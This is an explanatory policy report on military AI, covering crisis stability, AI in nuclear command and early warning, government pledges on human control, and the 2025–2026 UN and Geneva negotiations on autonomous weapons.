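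Faster analysis does not force leaders to decide faster. President Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded discussions during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, by Payne's count. Software that prepared their options in minutes could have left more time for debate and for messages to Moscow. This benefit is greatest when neither side faces an immediate attack. A ship's crew has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, and a government that expects its forces to be destroyed within the hour may feel it cannot wait.

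A RAND study for the US Air Force found that individual technologies usually enable a failure of deterrence and are rarely its main cause. It found that the danger is greatest when several technologies together worsen older problems. On this view, AI would matter most in a crisis that was already dangerous because of a territorial dispute, weak communication or a fear of surprise attack.

### Is there an AI arms race?

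In 2021 CNAS called concerns about an AI arms race overblown. It argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, like computers or the combustion engine, and that military spending on it was modest. Armed forces seemed to be adopting it much as they had adopted computers and networks over several decades.

Part of that argument is out of date, because CNAS expected military use of AI to be limited and gradual in the near term, and AI is now central to American targeting. But rapid adoption alone does not make an arms race, in which each side builds up mainly because the other does. An armed force might buy software to plan supply convoys even if it had no rival.

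The Washington think tank CNAS notes that governments may find it harder to judge each other's strength as military power moves into software. Satellite photographs don't reveal a model's abilities as they do missile numbers. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the concern that changing perceptions of power could cause unintended escalation. A government that can't tell how far ahead its rival is may assume the worst and cut its own testing, which gives the rival a reason to do the same. CNAS therefore thinks the more serious risk is a "race to the bottom" on safety.

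### Smaller states and armed groups

Military AI spreads more easily than missiles because much of it is civilian technology. A small state can buy a complete system from a foreign company or adapt commercial drones and software itself. Some developers publish models that anyone can download and modify, including the one that Elbaum and Panter used. Once someone has a copy, the developer cannot easily enforce rules against military use, and Rivera and colleagues note that safety training appears easy to undo.

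Armed groups have the same access to published models and commercial drones. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reports that Robin Geiss, the head of UNIDIR, said in October 2026 that such groups were already using AI to support operational planning, execution and logistics. UNIDIR was starting an initiative on the problem. The article names no group and gives no figures, so it is little evidence of how common or effective this use is. It doesn't mention weapons that select their own targets, and a role for AI in Sudan's drone strikes remains unproven.

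Planning and logistics software could let a small group organise attacks that once needed a larger staff. Because some groups have foreign backers, these attacks could worsen a crisis between states. If a group's drones hit an air base in a neighbouring country, that country may not know whether a foreign government supplied the target information, supplied only the drones or had no part in the attack. A government under pressure to respond quickly could retaliate against the wrong state.

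## What is special about AI in nuclear command and control?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures a state uses to oversee its nuclear weapons, order their use and release them. After a mistaken conventional strike, a government can still halt, apologise and pay compensation, but it cannot recall a nuclear ballistic missile once it is launched. Leaders who fear a surprise attack may also have only minutes to decide whether to fire. Most nuclear-armed governments have promised that a person will make the final decision, but they have said much less about software that may supply the information that person relies on.

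### From sensor to launch order

A missile launched from a silo on another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine offshore could take less than half that time. Satellites detect the heat of the launch, but ground radars can confirm it only after the missile rises above their horizon. Officers at a warning centre compare the signals and judge whether an attack is under way. Senior commanders then brief the leader, who may have ten minutes or less to choose from options that planners prepared in advance. If the leader orders a strike, staff authenticate the order and send a coded message to crews, who check the code and launch.

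Software could enter at every stage:

| Stage | What software could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Combine satellite and radar signals and filter out false ones | It reports an attack that is not happening, or misses a real one |
| Intelligence | Track a rival's missiles, submarines and messages | It mistakes an exercise for preparation for war |
| Planning | Propose targets and responses | It leaves out an option that could end the crisis |
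| Decision | Recommend a strike or, in principle, order one | Nobody is in a position to refuse |
| Communication and launch | Route orders and detect intruders | A fault or an enemy blocks or imitates an order |

Early warning matters most when a leader fears an incoming attack. A leader who considers using nuclear weapons first, for instance to avoid losing a conventional war, would rely more on intelligence and planning. A false report that a rival is loading warheads onto aircraft could then do as much damage as a false missile alert.

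Governments keep their use of AI in nuclear command and control secret. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, reproduces a comparison of American, Chinese and Russian sources by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. Sources in all three countries discuss AI for early warning, command and targeting, and Russian ones also mention planning for retaliation. The comparison is evidence of interest but not of deployment. The clearest official claim comes from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Its commander told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) by Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. The commander was describing the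 analysis of large data streams, so the statement does not show that software judges missile warnings.

Kimball also warns about the Pentagon's plan to connect nuclear and conventional command systems. If an enemy broke into a shared network to disrupt air strikes, U.S. leaders could mistake the intrusion for an attempt to disable their nuclear forces.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had to assess such alerts and report them to his superiors. Relations with Washington were tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier. Petrov reported a malfunction because he reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with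 five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov worked at the warning stage and had no authority to launch anything. His check came before any leader had to decide. A promise that only a human may order a nuclear strike would not have protected his post. A government could replace an officer like him with software that forwards every high-confidence alert and still keep that promise, because its leader would still make the decision.

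The case has limits as evidence. Petrov later put the odds of a false alarm at about even, so another officer could have reported an attack. His superiors might then have waited for radar confirmation, and nobody knows how close the alarm came to causing a launch. Supporters of AI can cite the case too, since better software might have recognised the reflections. ORF expects AI to process warning data more accurately, which could reduce false alarms and help prevent accidental launches.

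However, no country has fired nuclear missiles at another, so developers would have to train such software on test launches, space rockets and simulations. As with the brittle image classifiers described earlier, good results on those examples would not guarantee good results in a real attack.

Petrov's judgement about American intentions mattered because the probability that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm every ten years and never misses a real attack. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm that day is about 270 times as likely to be false as real. In a severe crisis, the daily chance might be one in a thousand, and the same alarm would have a nearly 80% chance of being real. On ordinary days, software that raised a tenth as many false alarms would still raise about 27 for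 every real attack it reported.

The satellite data are identical in both situations, so whoever judges the alert has to estimate separately whether the rival has a reason to attack. Leaders also have the most reason to believe an alarm during a crisis, when a false one would be most dangerous.

Reliable software could make that separate judgement harder to maintain, because officers who rarely see it make a mistake may come to trust it too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned in 2025 that using AI to merge many data sources could create "false confidence" in the picture that leaders receive. A leader who sees a single assessment may not know that the sensors behind it disagreed.

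### What governments have promised

In a 2022 working paper that Kimball quotes, the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States put similar language in its first draft of a political declaration on military AI in 2023 but dropped it from the current version.

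On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government recorded this in its own account of the meeting. The statement mattered because China had not joined the 2022 paper. The presidents did not define human control or set up a way to check it.

In a law passed in 2024, the US Congress said that AI must not compromise the principle that people carry out the president's nuclear decisions. Russia reported in May 2026 that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. The United States promised in its own 2026 report to keep a human "in the loop" in both informing and executing the president's decisions. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) reports that India told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva,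 in 2026 that human judgement must remain at the core of nuclear decisions.

Mexico took the issue to the UN General Assembly in 2025. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. They also urged nuclear weapon states to publish policies confirming that systems with AI will not start decisions on nuclear use on their own.

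The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The First Committee had approved the draft about a month earlier by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions (Bjertén and Varella, *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, 2025). All the nuclear weapons states opposed it or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, and China was one of those that abstained.

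### Why states that promise human control voted no

After the committee vote, France spoke for itself, Britain and the United States. The only reason France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) gives for opposing the text is that the text did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The three governments then repeated their 2022 promise almost word for word.

That complaint alone does not explain a vote against. Australia also wanted more about the opportunities of AI, but voted in favour because it thought the text would signal a demand for human control, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that Switzerland also voted in favour, though it said the text could have explained better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that Japan abstained because it wanted a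 better balance between risks and opportunities.

ORF thinks the major nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid commitments that might constrain them later. This is an outside interpretation, but it fits the difference between the resolution and the three governments' own promise. The governments chose the wording of their promise and can interpret it themselves. The resolution would let other countries ask what policy they had published and how they put it into practice, though it would not force them to answer. Mexico had assured the committee that the text created no new process and had no budgetary cost.

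Russia gave different reasons. Its delegate said that nuclear AI belongs in wider talks on strategic stability, mainly among states with nuclear weapons. The delegate also called the text premature because states have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so they could interpret any commitment in conflicting ways.

The objection about definitions has some merit, since diplomats in Geneva have long argued over similar words for autonomous weapons. But Russia's own report of May 2026 used terms that are just as undefined. A definition would also be easier to write if nuclear-armed governments explained what their officers do, and Kimball says the major ones have not held sustained talks with each other about this.

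Some supporters found the text too weak. Egypt voted for it but regretted that Mexico had made it much less ambitious in order to win over nuclear weapon states, none of which voted for it. Switzerland said the text did not address the particular demands of human control over nuclear weapons or explain concretely how states should follow up. The Swiss delegate also warned against exaggeration, since one paragraph seemed to imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

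States remained divided in 2026. The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties include the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (Arms Control Today, 2026). On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from that conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

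### Does the promise cover what a leader sees?

The answer depends on how the statements are worded. One way to compare them is to ask whether each would require an officer in Petrov's position to judge a missile warning.

| Statement | What people must control | Would an officer have to judge the warning? |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision | Probably, if judging a warning counts as critical |
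| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US law, 2024 | Carrying out the president's decisions | No |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Unclear, because some governments treat early warning as separate |
| Russian report, 2026 | The field of nuclear weapons in general | Unclear, because the wording is broad and vague |
| US report, 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Probably |

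Even the broader promises allow human control that is only nominal. An officer who has 20 seconds to confirm a software assessment, and no access to the radar data behind it, still counts as "involved" in informing the president. Petrov could do more because he had reason to doubt the system, some independent evidence and a few minutes to think.

Kimball therefore proposes that AI used for early warning have no physical connection to launch authority, and that no one use AI-assisted software to select nuclear targets or to adapt them during a war. Such rules are clearer than "human control", since an engineer can check whether a connection exists. But a person can still pass on a false claim from an AI system, as an American analyst did by putting a chatbot's claim about a Chinese ship into an intelligence report. Separation would prevent software from launching a weapon by itself, but a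 leader could still order a launch because of what the software reported.

### Can anyone check it, and does it matter?

Satellites cannot show what software runs in a command bunker. To check it, inspectors would need access to some of a state's most secret systems, and what they learned could help an enemy attack those systems. Their findings would apply only to the version they examined, because the state could install another the next day. A state could perhaps show visitors that launching a missile takes two people and a physical key, but this would not prove that no other route to a launch exists, or show how warnings of an attack reach the leader.

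Verification may matter less for the final decision to launch than it seems, because leaders have their own reasons to keep control of nuclear weapons. The strongest exception is a government that fears an enemy could kill its leaders before they give an order. By most accounts, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that case in the 1980s. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership failed, the system could pass launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker. Perimeter kept people in the launch chain, but a state with the same fear and better software might be tempted to remove them. A promise not to do so would be useful to its rivals, but they would have trouble believing it.

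Self-interest gives less protection at the earlier stages. A government may believe that faster warning software makes it safer and that an officer who pauses to question the software is a weakness. Its rival might respond by speeding up its own warning system. A promise of restraint at these stages would limit something governments want to do, so it would achieve more if they kept it, but outsiders would also have more reason to doubt that they were keeping it.

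An unverifiable promise can still matter inside the government that makes it. Officials can cite it when they refuse a contract or demand a test, and legislators can ask whether a new program complies. A law gives them a firmer basis than a diplomatic statement, which a new leader can drop without a vote. Abroad, a promise gives rivals something specific to ask about, and RSIS sees resolution 80/23 as a platform for continuing that conversation. But if the promise is narrow, leaders may treat the danger as solved once they have agreed that a person must give the order. That agreement would have done little to protect Petrov's superiors from acting on a false warning if he had told them that five missiles were on their way.

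## Should autonomous weapons get new binding rules?

Far more governments can build or buy autonomous conventional weapons than the nine that have to decide how much software to allow in nuclear command. Diplomats in Geneva have argued since 2014 about rules for autonomous weapons. They agree that humanitarian law covers these weapons but disagree about whether that law is enough or states need a treaty with specific bans and limits.

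### What the law already forbids

Humanitarian law prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that the user can't direct at a specific military objective or whose effects the user can't limit as the law requires. An army that released drones over a city and programmed them to hit anything warm would break this existing rule. It would probably also kill wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects.

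Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that Moscow saw no convincing case for more restrictions, and that the advantages of autonomous weapons could reduce the harm from their use, according to a United Nations transcript. General rules can also cover new technology, as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians applies to software that nobody had imagined when states adopted that duty. A treaty that listed forbidden techniques could soon be out of date, or could forbid a weapon that would have spared civilians. India told the September meeting that any framework should avoid stigmatising the technology or hindering legitimate research.

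However, general rules leave the hard details to each army. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target, to destroy tanks in a valley over two hours. The law requires the commander to expect that the attack will distinguish tanks from tractors, but it sets no numerical limit on the software's error rate, the search area or the search time. One army's lawyers might approve a search of a whole province for six hours while another's reject even the valley, and neither army has to publish its reasons. Austria warned at the September meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine the law.

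Armies face similar uncertainty with artillery, and manuals, trials and shared practice can narrow it. The history of bombing suggests that this may take decades. Jurists drafted rules for air warfare in 1923, but governments never adopted them as a treaty. No treaty explicitly banned treating a whole city as one target until 1977.

Opponents of a treaty also point out that a government willing to ignore existing law would ignore a new one. That is probably true of the worst offenders. A treaty would matter more to governments that want to comply but interpret existing law differently, and to companies and allies deciding what to supply.

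### Who answers for a wrong strike

If the munition in the valley hit a tractor and killed the farmer, prosecutors would have trouble convicting the commander, who wanted to destroy tanks and relied on a weapon that had passed its tests. War crimes generally require intent, though some courts accept recklessness. Superiors can also be guilty of crimes they failed to prevent their subordinates from committing, but that rule wouldn't apply here because a munition can't commit a crime.

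The operator launched the weapon as ordered and never saw the tractor. The maker's engineers may have known that the software sometimes made such mistakes, but not that it would make this one. Companies also have protections in civil courts. American courts, for example, often shield contractors that built equipment to government specifications.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, told Reuters that some governments see an accountability gap because humanitarian law places duties on states and individuals but not on machines. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, describes the American answer, which is that people remain responsible for obeying the law and can't delegate that responsibility to a machine. The expert group adopted this principle in 2019 with American help. On this view, a commander who uses a weapon without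 understanding what it might do is at fault. The state also remains responsible for unlawful acts by its forces, whichever person or program caused them.

The gap is therefore narrower than some critics suggest. The UN mission that examined the Minab school strike treated recklessness as enough for a war crime, and a court could do the same for a commander who deployed a weapon with a known fault. But the court would need the test results, the weapon's logs and the briefing the commander received. A duty to keep such records would probably do more to close the gap than a new crime would.

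People also escape punishment when no AI is involved. After the crew of a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the US government prosecuted nobody and did not compensate the victims' families until 1996.

### What a treaty would add

The Red Cross wants a treaty with two prohibitions and a set of restrictions. One prohibition would cover weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict, which existing law already largely rules out. The other would cover weapons that target people. This would be new law, since enemy soldiers are lawful targets unless they are wounded, captured or surrendering.

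The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why the ICRC wants rules that go further than existing law. The organisation finds it hard to imagine using autonomous weapons that target people in a realistic battle without seriously endangering civilians and soldiers trying to surrender. It expects police forces to acquire such weapons too, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. It also fears that armed groups and criminals would get hold of them.

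The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. An autonomous weapon aimed at tanks would remain legal, even though each tank has a crew inside. A drone that steers itself into a soldier its pilot has marked would probably remain legal too, because the pilot chose the target. A drone that searched a trench for soldiers by itself would be illegal.

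An army short of infantry has a reason to object to this, because drones that find attackers by themselves could hold a trench line after jamming cut off their pilots. A government facing invasion might decide that this benefit outweighs the risk to soldiers who surrender.

The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that an army uses to move troops. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but it may be back on its normal route when the weapon strikes. A tank's status does not change in this way. The rule would bar autonomous weapons from attacking some lawful targets, such as a lorry carrying shells or a bridge on a supply route, though crews could still attack these with other weapons. The expert group's draft still contained this limit in December 2025, but the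 July 2026 draft did not.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres also wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. In October 2023, he and the ICRC's president called on states to conclude one by 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, 2023), and they renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and wants the treaty to refer to human rights law, which would extend it to policing.

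A treaty would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count mines and watch soldiers destroy them, but a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into one that picks its own targets, and another update can reverse the change before an inspection. The parties would have to rely on recovered weapons, leaked documents and patterns of use, which may show a violation after the fact but cannot show that a state has no forbidden software.

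### Where governments stand

The United States and Russia both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, but they behave differently in the talks. At the September meeting, the American delegate praised the expert group's definition and listed remaining work, including more detail on how existing law applies and on when a state must review a modified weapon. The delegate also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law. At the November review conference, diplomats said Russia obstructed the talks in bad faith while American delegates sought consensus, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays a Guardian report.

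Russia also opposes discussing autonomous weapons outside the convention. Israel, the United States and Russia opposed binding rules on the timetable that about 100 states wanted, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters' reporting.

China's position is less clear. Antena 3 lists it among the states that support a new protocol or are open to one. In September China's delegate said only that Beijing supports the continued development of rules within the convention and wants a mandate that every party can accept. Such support commits China to little while Russia and the United States object, because the convention works by consensus.

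Reports also conflict on Europe's position. Antena 3 describes European states as open to a protocol, but lists Britain, France and Germany, along with Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among those that prefer a non-binding agreement. France told the September meeting that the next mandate could be to negotiate an "instrument", a word that does not commit it to a treaty, and that it would accept less for the sake of consensus. Turkey has ruled out using the group's work as a basis for a binding text.

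Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the case for a treaty, and before the review conference they proposed that the parties start negotiating one. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained to the Los Angeles Times that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

Counts of supporters vary because they measure different commitments. The strictest count is probably in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which found that 76 states had said they were ready to move to negotiations. Seventy of them are parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 members. A year earlier, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, 42 states had endorsed a similar statement that Brazil delivered.

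### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The table sets the non-binding elements that the expert group agreed beside what it cut or left for later.

| Subject | Agreed | Cut or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A weapon system capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets without human intervention | Whether later talks will revise it |
| Prohibitions | Systems that can't comply with humanitarian law | A ban on weapons that target people |
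| Human role | Control and human judgment, as needed to comply with the law | How much control, and at what moment |
| Types of target | No general limit | The limit to objects that are military by nature |
| Development and testing | Measures to reduce risk; legal reviews under each state's existing duties | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability; reviews of modified systems |
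| Responsibility | General measures on accountability | How to put them into practice |

The group took years to settle the definition. An earlier wording, which Sari (2026) quotes, covered weapons able to find and attack a target "without intervention by a human operating the system". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day that the group understood the final version to depend on what a system can do, not on its designer's purpose or its main function. A drone that usually flies under remote control but has an automatic attack mode would therefore count. If the definition depended on purpose or main function, a manufacturer could avoid the rules by describing autonomy as a secondary feature.

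The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which affects weapons in common use. If a headquarters identifies a particular column of tanks and fires missiles that divide the tanks among themselves, people have chosen the group, so the missiles appear to fall outside the definition. If the headquarters fires a munition to attack any tank it finds in a valley, the munition selects the targets, and the definition applies.

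The prohibitions add little to existing law. The July draft banned using an autonomous weapon if the user could not anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. Turkey said it understood the report's "must" clauses to reflect only the duties each state already has. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on its reading the clause on legal reviews gives it no new obligations.

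The group made some of its largest cuts to the text in the final days. Human Rights Watch says these included references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and that Russia and the United States insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The text also now refers to humanitarian law instead of international law as a whole, which leaves out police use in peacetime, one of the ICRC's main concerns.

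The requirements on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability may be the most serious loss. The ICRC had argued that they put the ban on indiscriminate weapons into practice, since a commander can limit a weapon's effects only if it behaves predictably. The remaining requirement is that people can understand how a weapon works in different circumstances and what effects to expect. A weapon that keeps no log could arguably meet it, but investigators would then have little evidence to work with after a wrong strike.

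Part of the difficulty was the choice between "shall" and "should". On 3 September the chair deleted a paragraph that Austria said dealt with manufacturing, among other matters. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair did so because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" could have made existing duties seem optional. The group will keep facing this problem until it decides whether it is writing law.

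Supporters and opponents of a treaty could nevertheless accept the result. Austria said the text fell well below its expectations but wanted negotiations to be based on it. Switzerland regretted several omissions and said it was open to combining a binding instrument with a non-binding one. Human Rights Watch also considered the text a sufficient start.

### The October vote and the November conference

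In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly votes on the committee's texts separately, usually in December. The ICRC read the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, A News reports. The Assembly's text from the previous year was more cautious, asking the convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

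Support for resolutions on autonomous weapons has hardly changed. The first won 164 votes in 2023, and Stop Killer Robots counted 161 in 2024. Meanwhile, the number of states ready to negotiate rose from 42 to 76 in a year. Voting for a resolution is easy for a government, so the number ready to negotiate is a better guide to how many would do the work of writing a treaty.

At the review conference in Geneva the next month, the seven countries' proposal failed. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the parties chose a weaker verb. The conference ended on 21 November with a new mandate to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument within two years. The expert group may also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

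This goes further than the old mandate, under which the group only formulated elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding text remained open. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and Stop Killer Robots called the result watered down. Both readings are defensible, because the experts now have to write a whole instrument but any party can still stop them from recommending that it be binding.

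Earlier hopes for these talks are a reason for caution. After the previous review conference, the ICRC (2021) said it was confident that states would find a path to a binding instrument the following year.

Even if the parties to the convention adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons in late 2028, it would not take effect immediately. A protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have accepted it. The latest one, on unexploded munitions left behind by wars, was adopted in 2003 and took three years to enter into force. At that pace, the new protocol would take effect in late 2031, and it would bind only the states that had joined it.

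### Four routes to a rule

Governments that want new rules can stay in Geneva or go elsewhere. The estimates below rest on earlier treaties, so they are rough.

| Route | Speed | Likely content | Who would join | Effect on states that stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol under the convention | Text in 2028 at the earliest | Close to existing law | Possibly the main military powers | Weak, since each state can refuse the protocol |
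| Non-binding text | 2028, or sooner outside the convention | Possibly more detail on testing and reviews | Most states, perhaps including the United States | A standard that critics can cite |
| General Assembly negotiation | From seven months to over six years in past cases | Stronger bans, since a majority can decide | Most treaty supporters; some powers might attend but not sign | Political pressure with UN backing |
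| Treaty among willing states | Under 18 months in two past cases | Probably the strongest bans | Committed states, few major producers | Stigma, and limits on trade and joint operations |

In 1995 the parties to the convention agreed by consensus to prohibit lasers designed to blind people, before any army had built its plans around them. The United States, Russia and China all later joined that protocol. But several armies are already investing heavily in autonomous drones.

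Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can require a conference on a new protocol even if one objects. The 70 parties that say they are ready to negotiate would be enough. By established practice, however, the conference would have to adopt the protocol by consensus, so a single objector could probably still block it.

A non-binding text could reach states that would never sign a treaty. It could also cover technical matters, such as how to test a system after an update, that diplomats might find too detailed for a protocol. But a government can abandon it without legal consequences, and treaty supporters fear that others would treat it as a substitute for a treaty.

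Moving the talks to the General Assembly would remove the veto. Negotiators there completed the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons about seven months after the Assembly ordered the talks, but the nuclear-armed states did not take part. The Arms Trade Treaty took more than six years from the Assembly's first resolution, and the United States signed it but never ratified it. In 2023, Stop Killer Robots suspected that some states wanted a long mandate in Geneva to keep the issue from developing in the Assembly.

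The bans on landmines and cluster munitions are the main precedents for a treaty among willing states. Canada launched the landmine talks in October 1996, and governments signed a complete ban 14 months later. Norway began the talks on cluster munitions in February 2007, and negotiators adopted a ban in May 2008. Both negotiations moved quickly because the states that wanted to keep the weapons could not block the text.

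The landmine ban also influenced countries that never joined. The United States stayed out, but its forces have used almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991, and legal trade in them nearly stopped. The ban was less effective in a major war. Russia, which also stayed out, has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then left the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Such a ban seems to hold best where its members do not face a dangerous neighbour that has not joined.

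Autonomous weapons are in some ways harder to regulate than landmines. Armies had decades of experience with mines when they gave them up, and many generals thought them of limited use. The military value of autonomous drones is still rising, particularly where jamming is heavy. Photographs of mine victims also moved the public, whereas outsiders often can't tell whether a pilot or a program guided a drone.

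In other ways, agreement should be easier. The landmine treaty required members to give up a whole class of weapon. The treaty that the ICRC proposes would let them keep autonomous air-defence and anti-tank weapons, so a state with a hostile neighbour would lose less by joining. Members could also refuse to sell forbidden systems or allow them in joint exercises, which would affect companies and allies outside the treaty.

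In den Bosch said in March that some countries might pursue a separate treaty if the parties failed to agree. Such a treaty might not attract all 76 states that say they are ready to negotiate. South Africa wants negotiations to start but warned in September against moving them outside the convention, because competing forums could deepen divisions. India and South Korea, which have not backed a binding treaty, also fear fragmentation.

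Any group of states negotiating a separate treaty could use the September elements as its first draft and restore the ban on weapons that target people and the requirement that weapons be traceable. The United States and Russia have already accepted the definition by consensus, so it would be harder for them to argue that a treaty using it is based on a misunderstanding of the technology.

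## How could states govern military AI beyond autonomous weapons?

On 30 October 2026, 171 states voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee for a resolution on military AI as a whole. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, as Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, an article on the South Korean government's website. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts in December. South Korea and the Netherlands have led such a resolution every year since 2024, and this one won the most votes. The dialogue would put decision-support software, which the talks on autonomous weapons do not cover, on the UN's agenda.

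### Why the weapons talks leave decision support out

The expert group in Geneva has a mandate only for lethal autonomous weapons, which it defines as working without human intervention. Maven, Habsora and Lavender fall outside the talks because they are programs that propose targets, not weapons, and an officer's approval counts as human intervention, however little time the officer takes.

The difference between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system can be small in practice. Suppose an army owns a munition that finds and attacks rocket launchers by itself. Its engineers remove the automatic mode, so the munition now sends a picture to an officer, who has five seconds to press a button. The munition no longer meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, but if the officer always presses the button, it hits the same targets. An army could comply with a future treaty on autonomous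 weapons by adding such a step, and without separate rules for decision support, it would not have to show that the officer's approval was meaningful.

There are practical reasons for keeping decision support separate from autonomous weapons. Experts needed years to define an autonomous weapon, and decision support is a broader category, since it includes both software that schedules fuel deliveries and software that ranks people for attack. Many governments also regard how their headquarters make decisions as an internal matter, and would probably resist outside rules on it more strongly than rules on a weapon.

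### What rules for decision support could contain

At the UN's first meeting on military AI, in June 2026, participants considered measures ranging from information exchanges to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Klare reports that some also considered a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems.

A complete ban on AI targeting software would be simple but hard to justify, because it would stop both software that produces thousands of targets a day and software that compares a proposed target with recent images and warns that the building is now a school. States could instead forbid particular functions, for instance by allowing software that looks for tanks but forbidding software that proposes individual people as targets because of their contacts and movements. As in the Red Cross proposal on autonomous weapons, the reasoning would be that sensors are far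 less reliable at determining a person's status than at recognising a tank. An army whose opponents wear no uniforms would object that its analysts traced such contacts long before they had AI, and that forbidding the software would only slow them down.

States could also regulate the human review of targets instead of the software. A rule might set a minimum review time per target, require one piece of evidence that did not come through the system, or limit how many targets one person may approve in a shift. The staffing needed would be modest for a large armed force. US forces carried out about 355 strikes a day in the Iran campaign. If each strike had its own target and two people had each spent 30 minutes reviewing it, the reviews would have taken 355 hours a day, or about 45 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 125 people.

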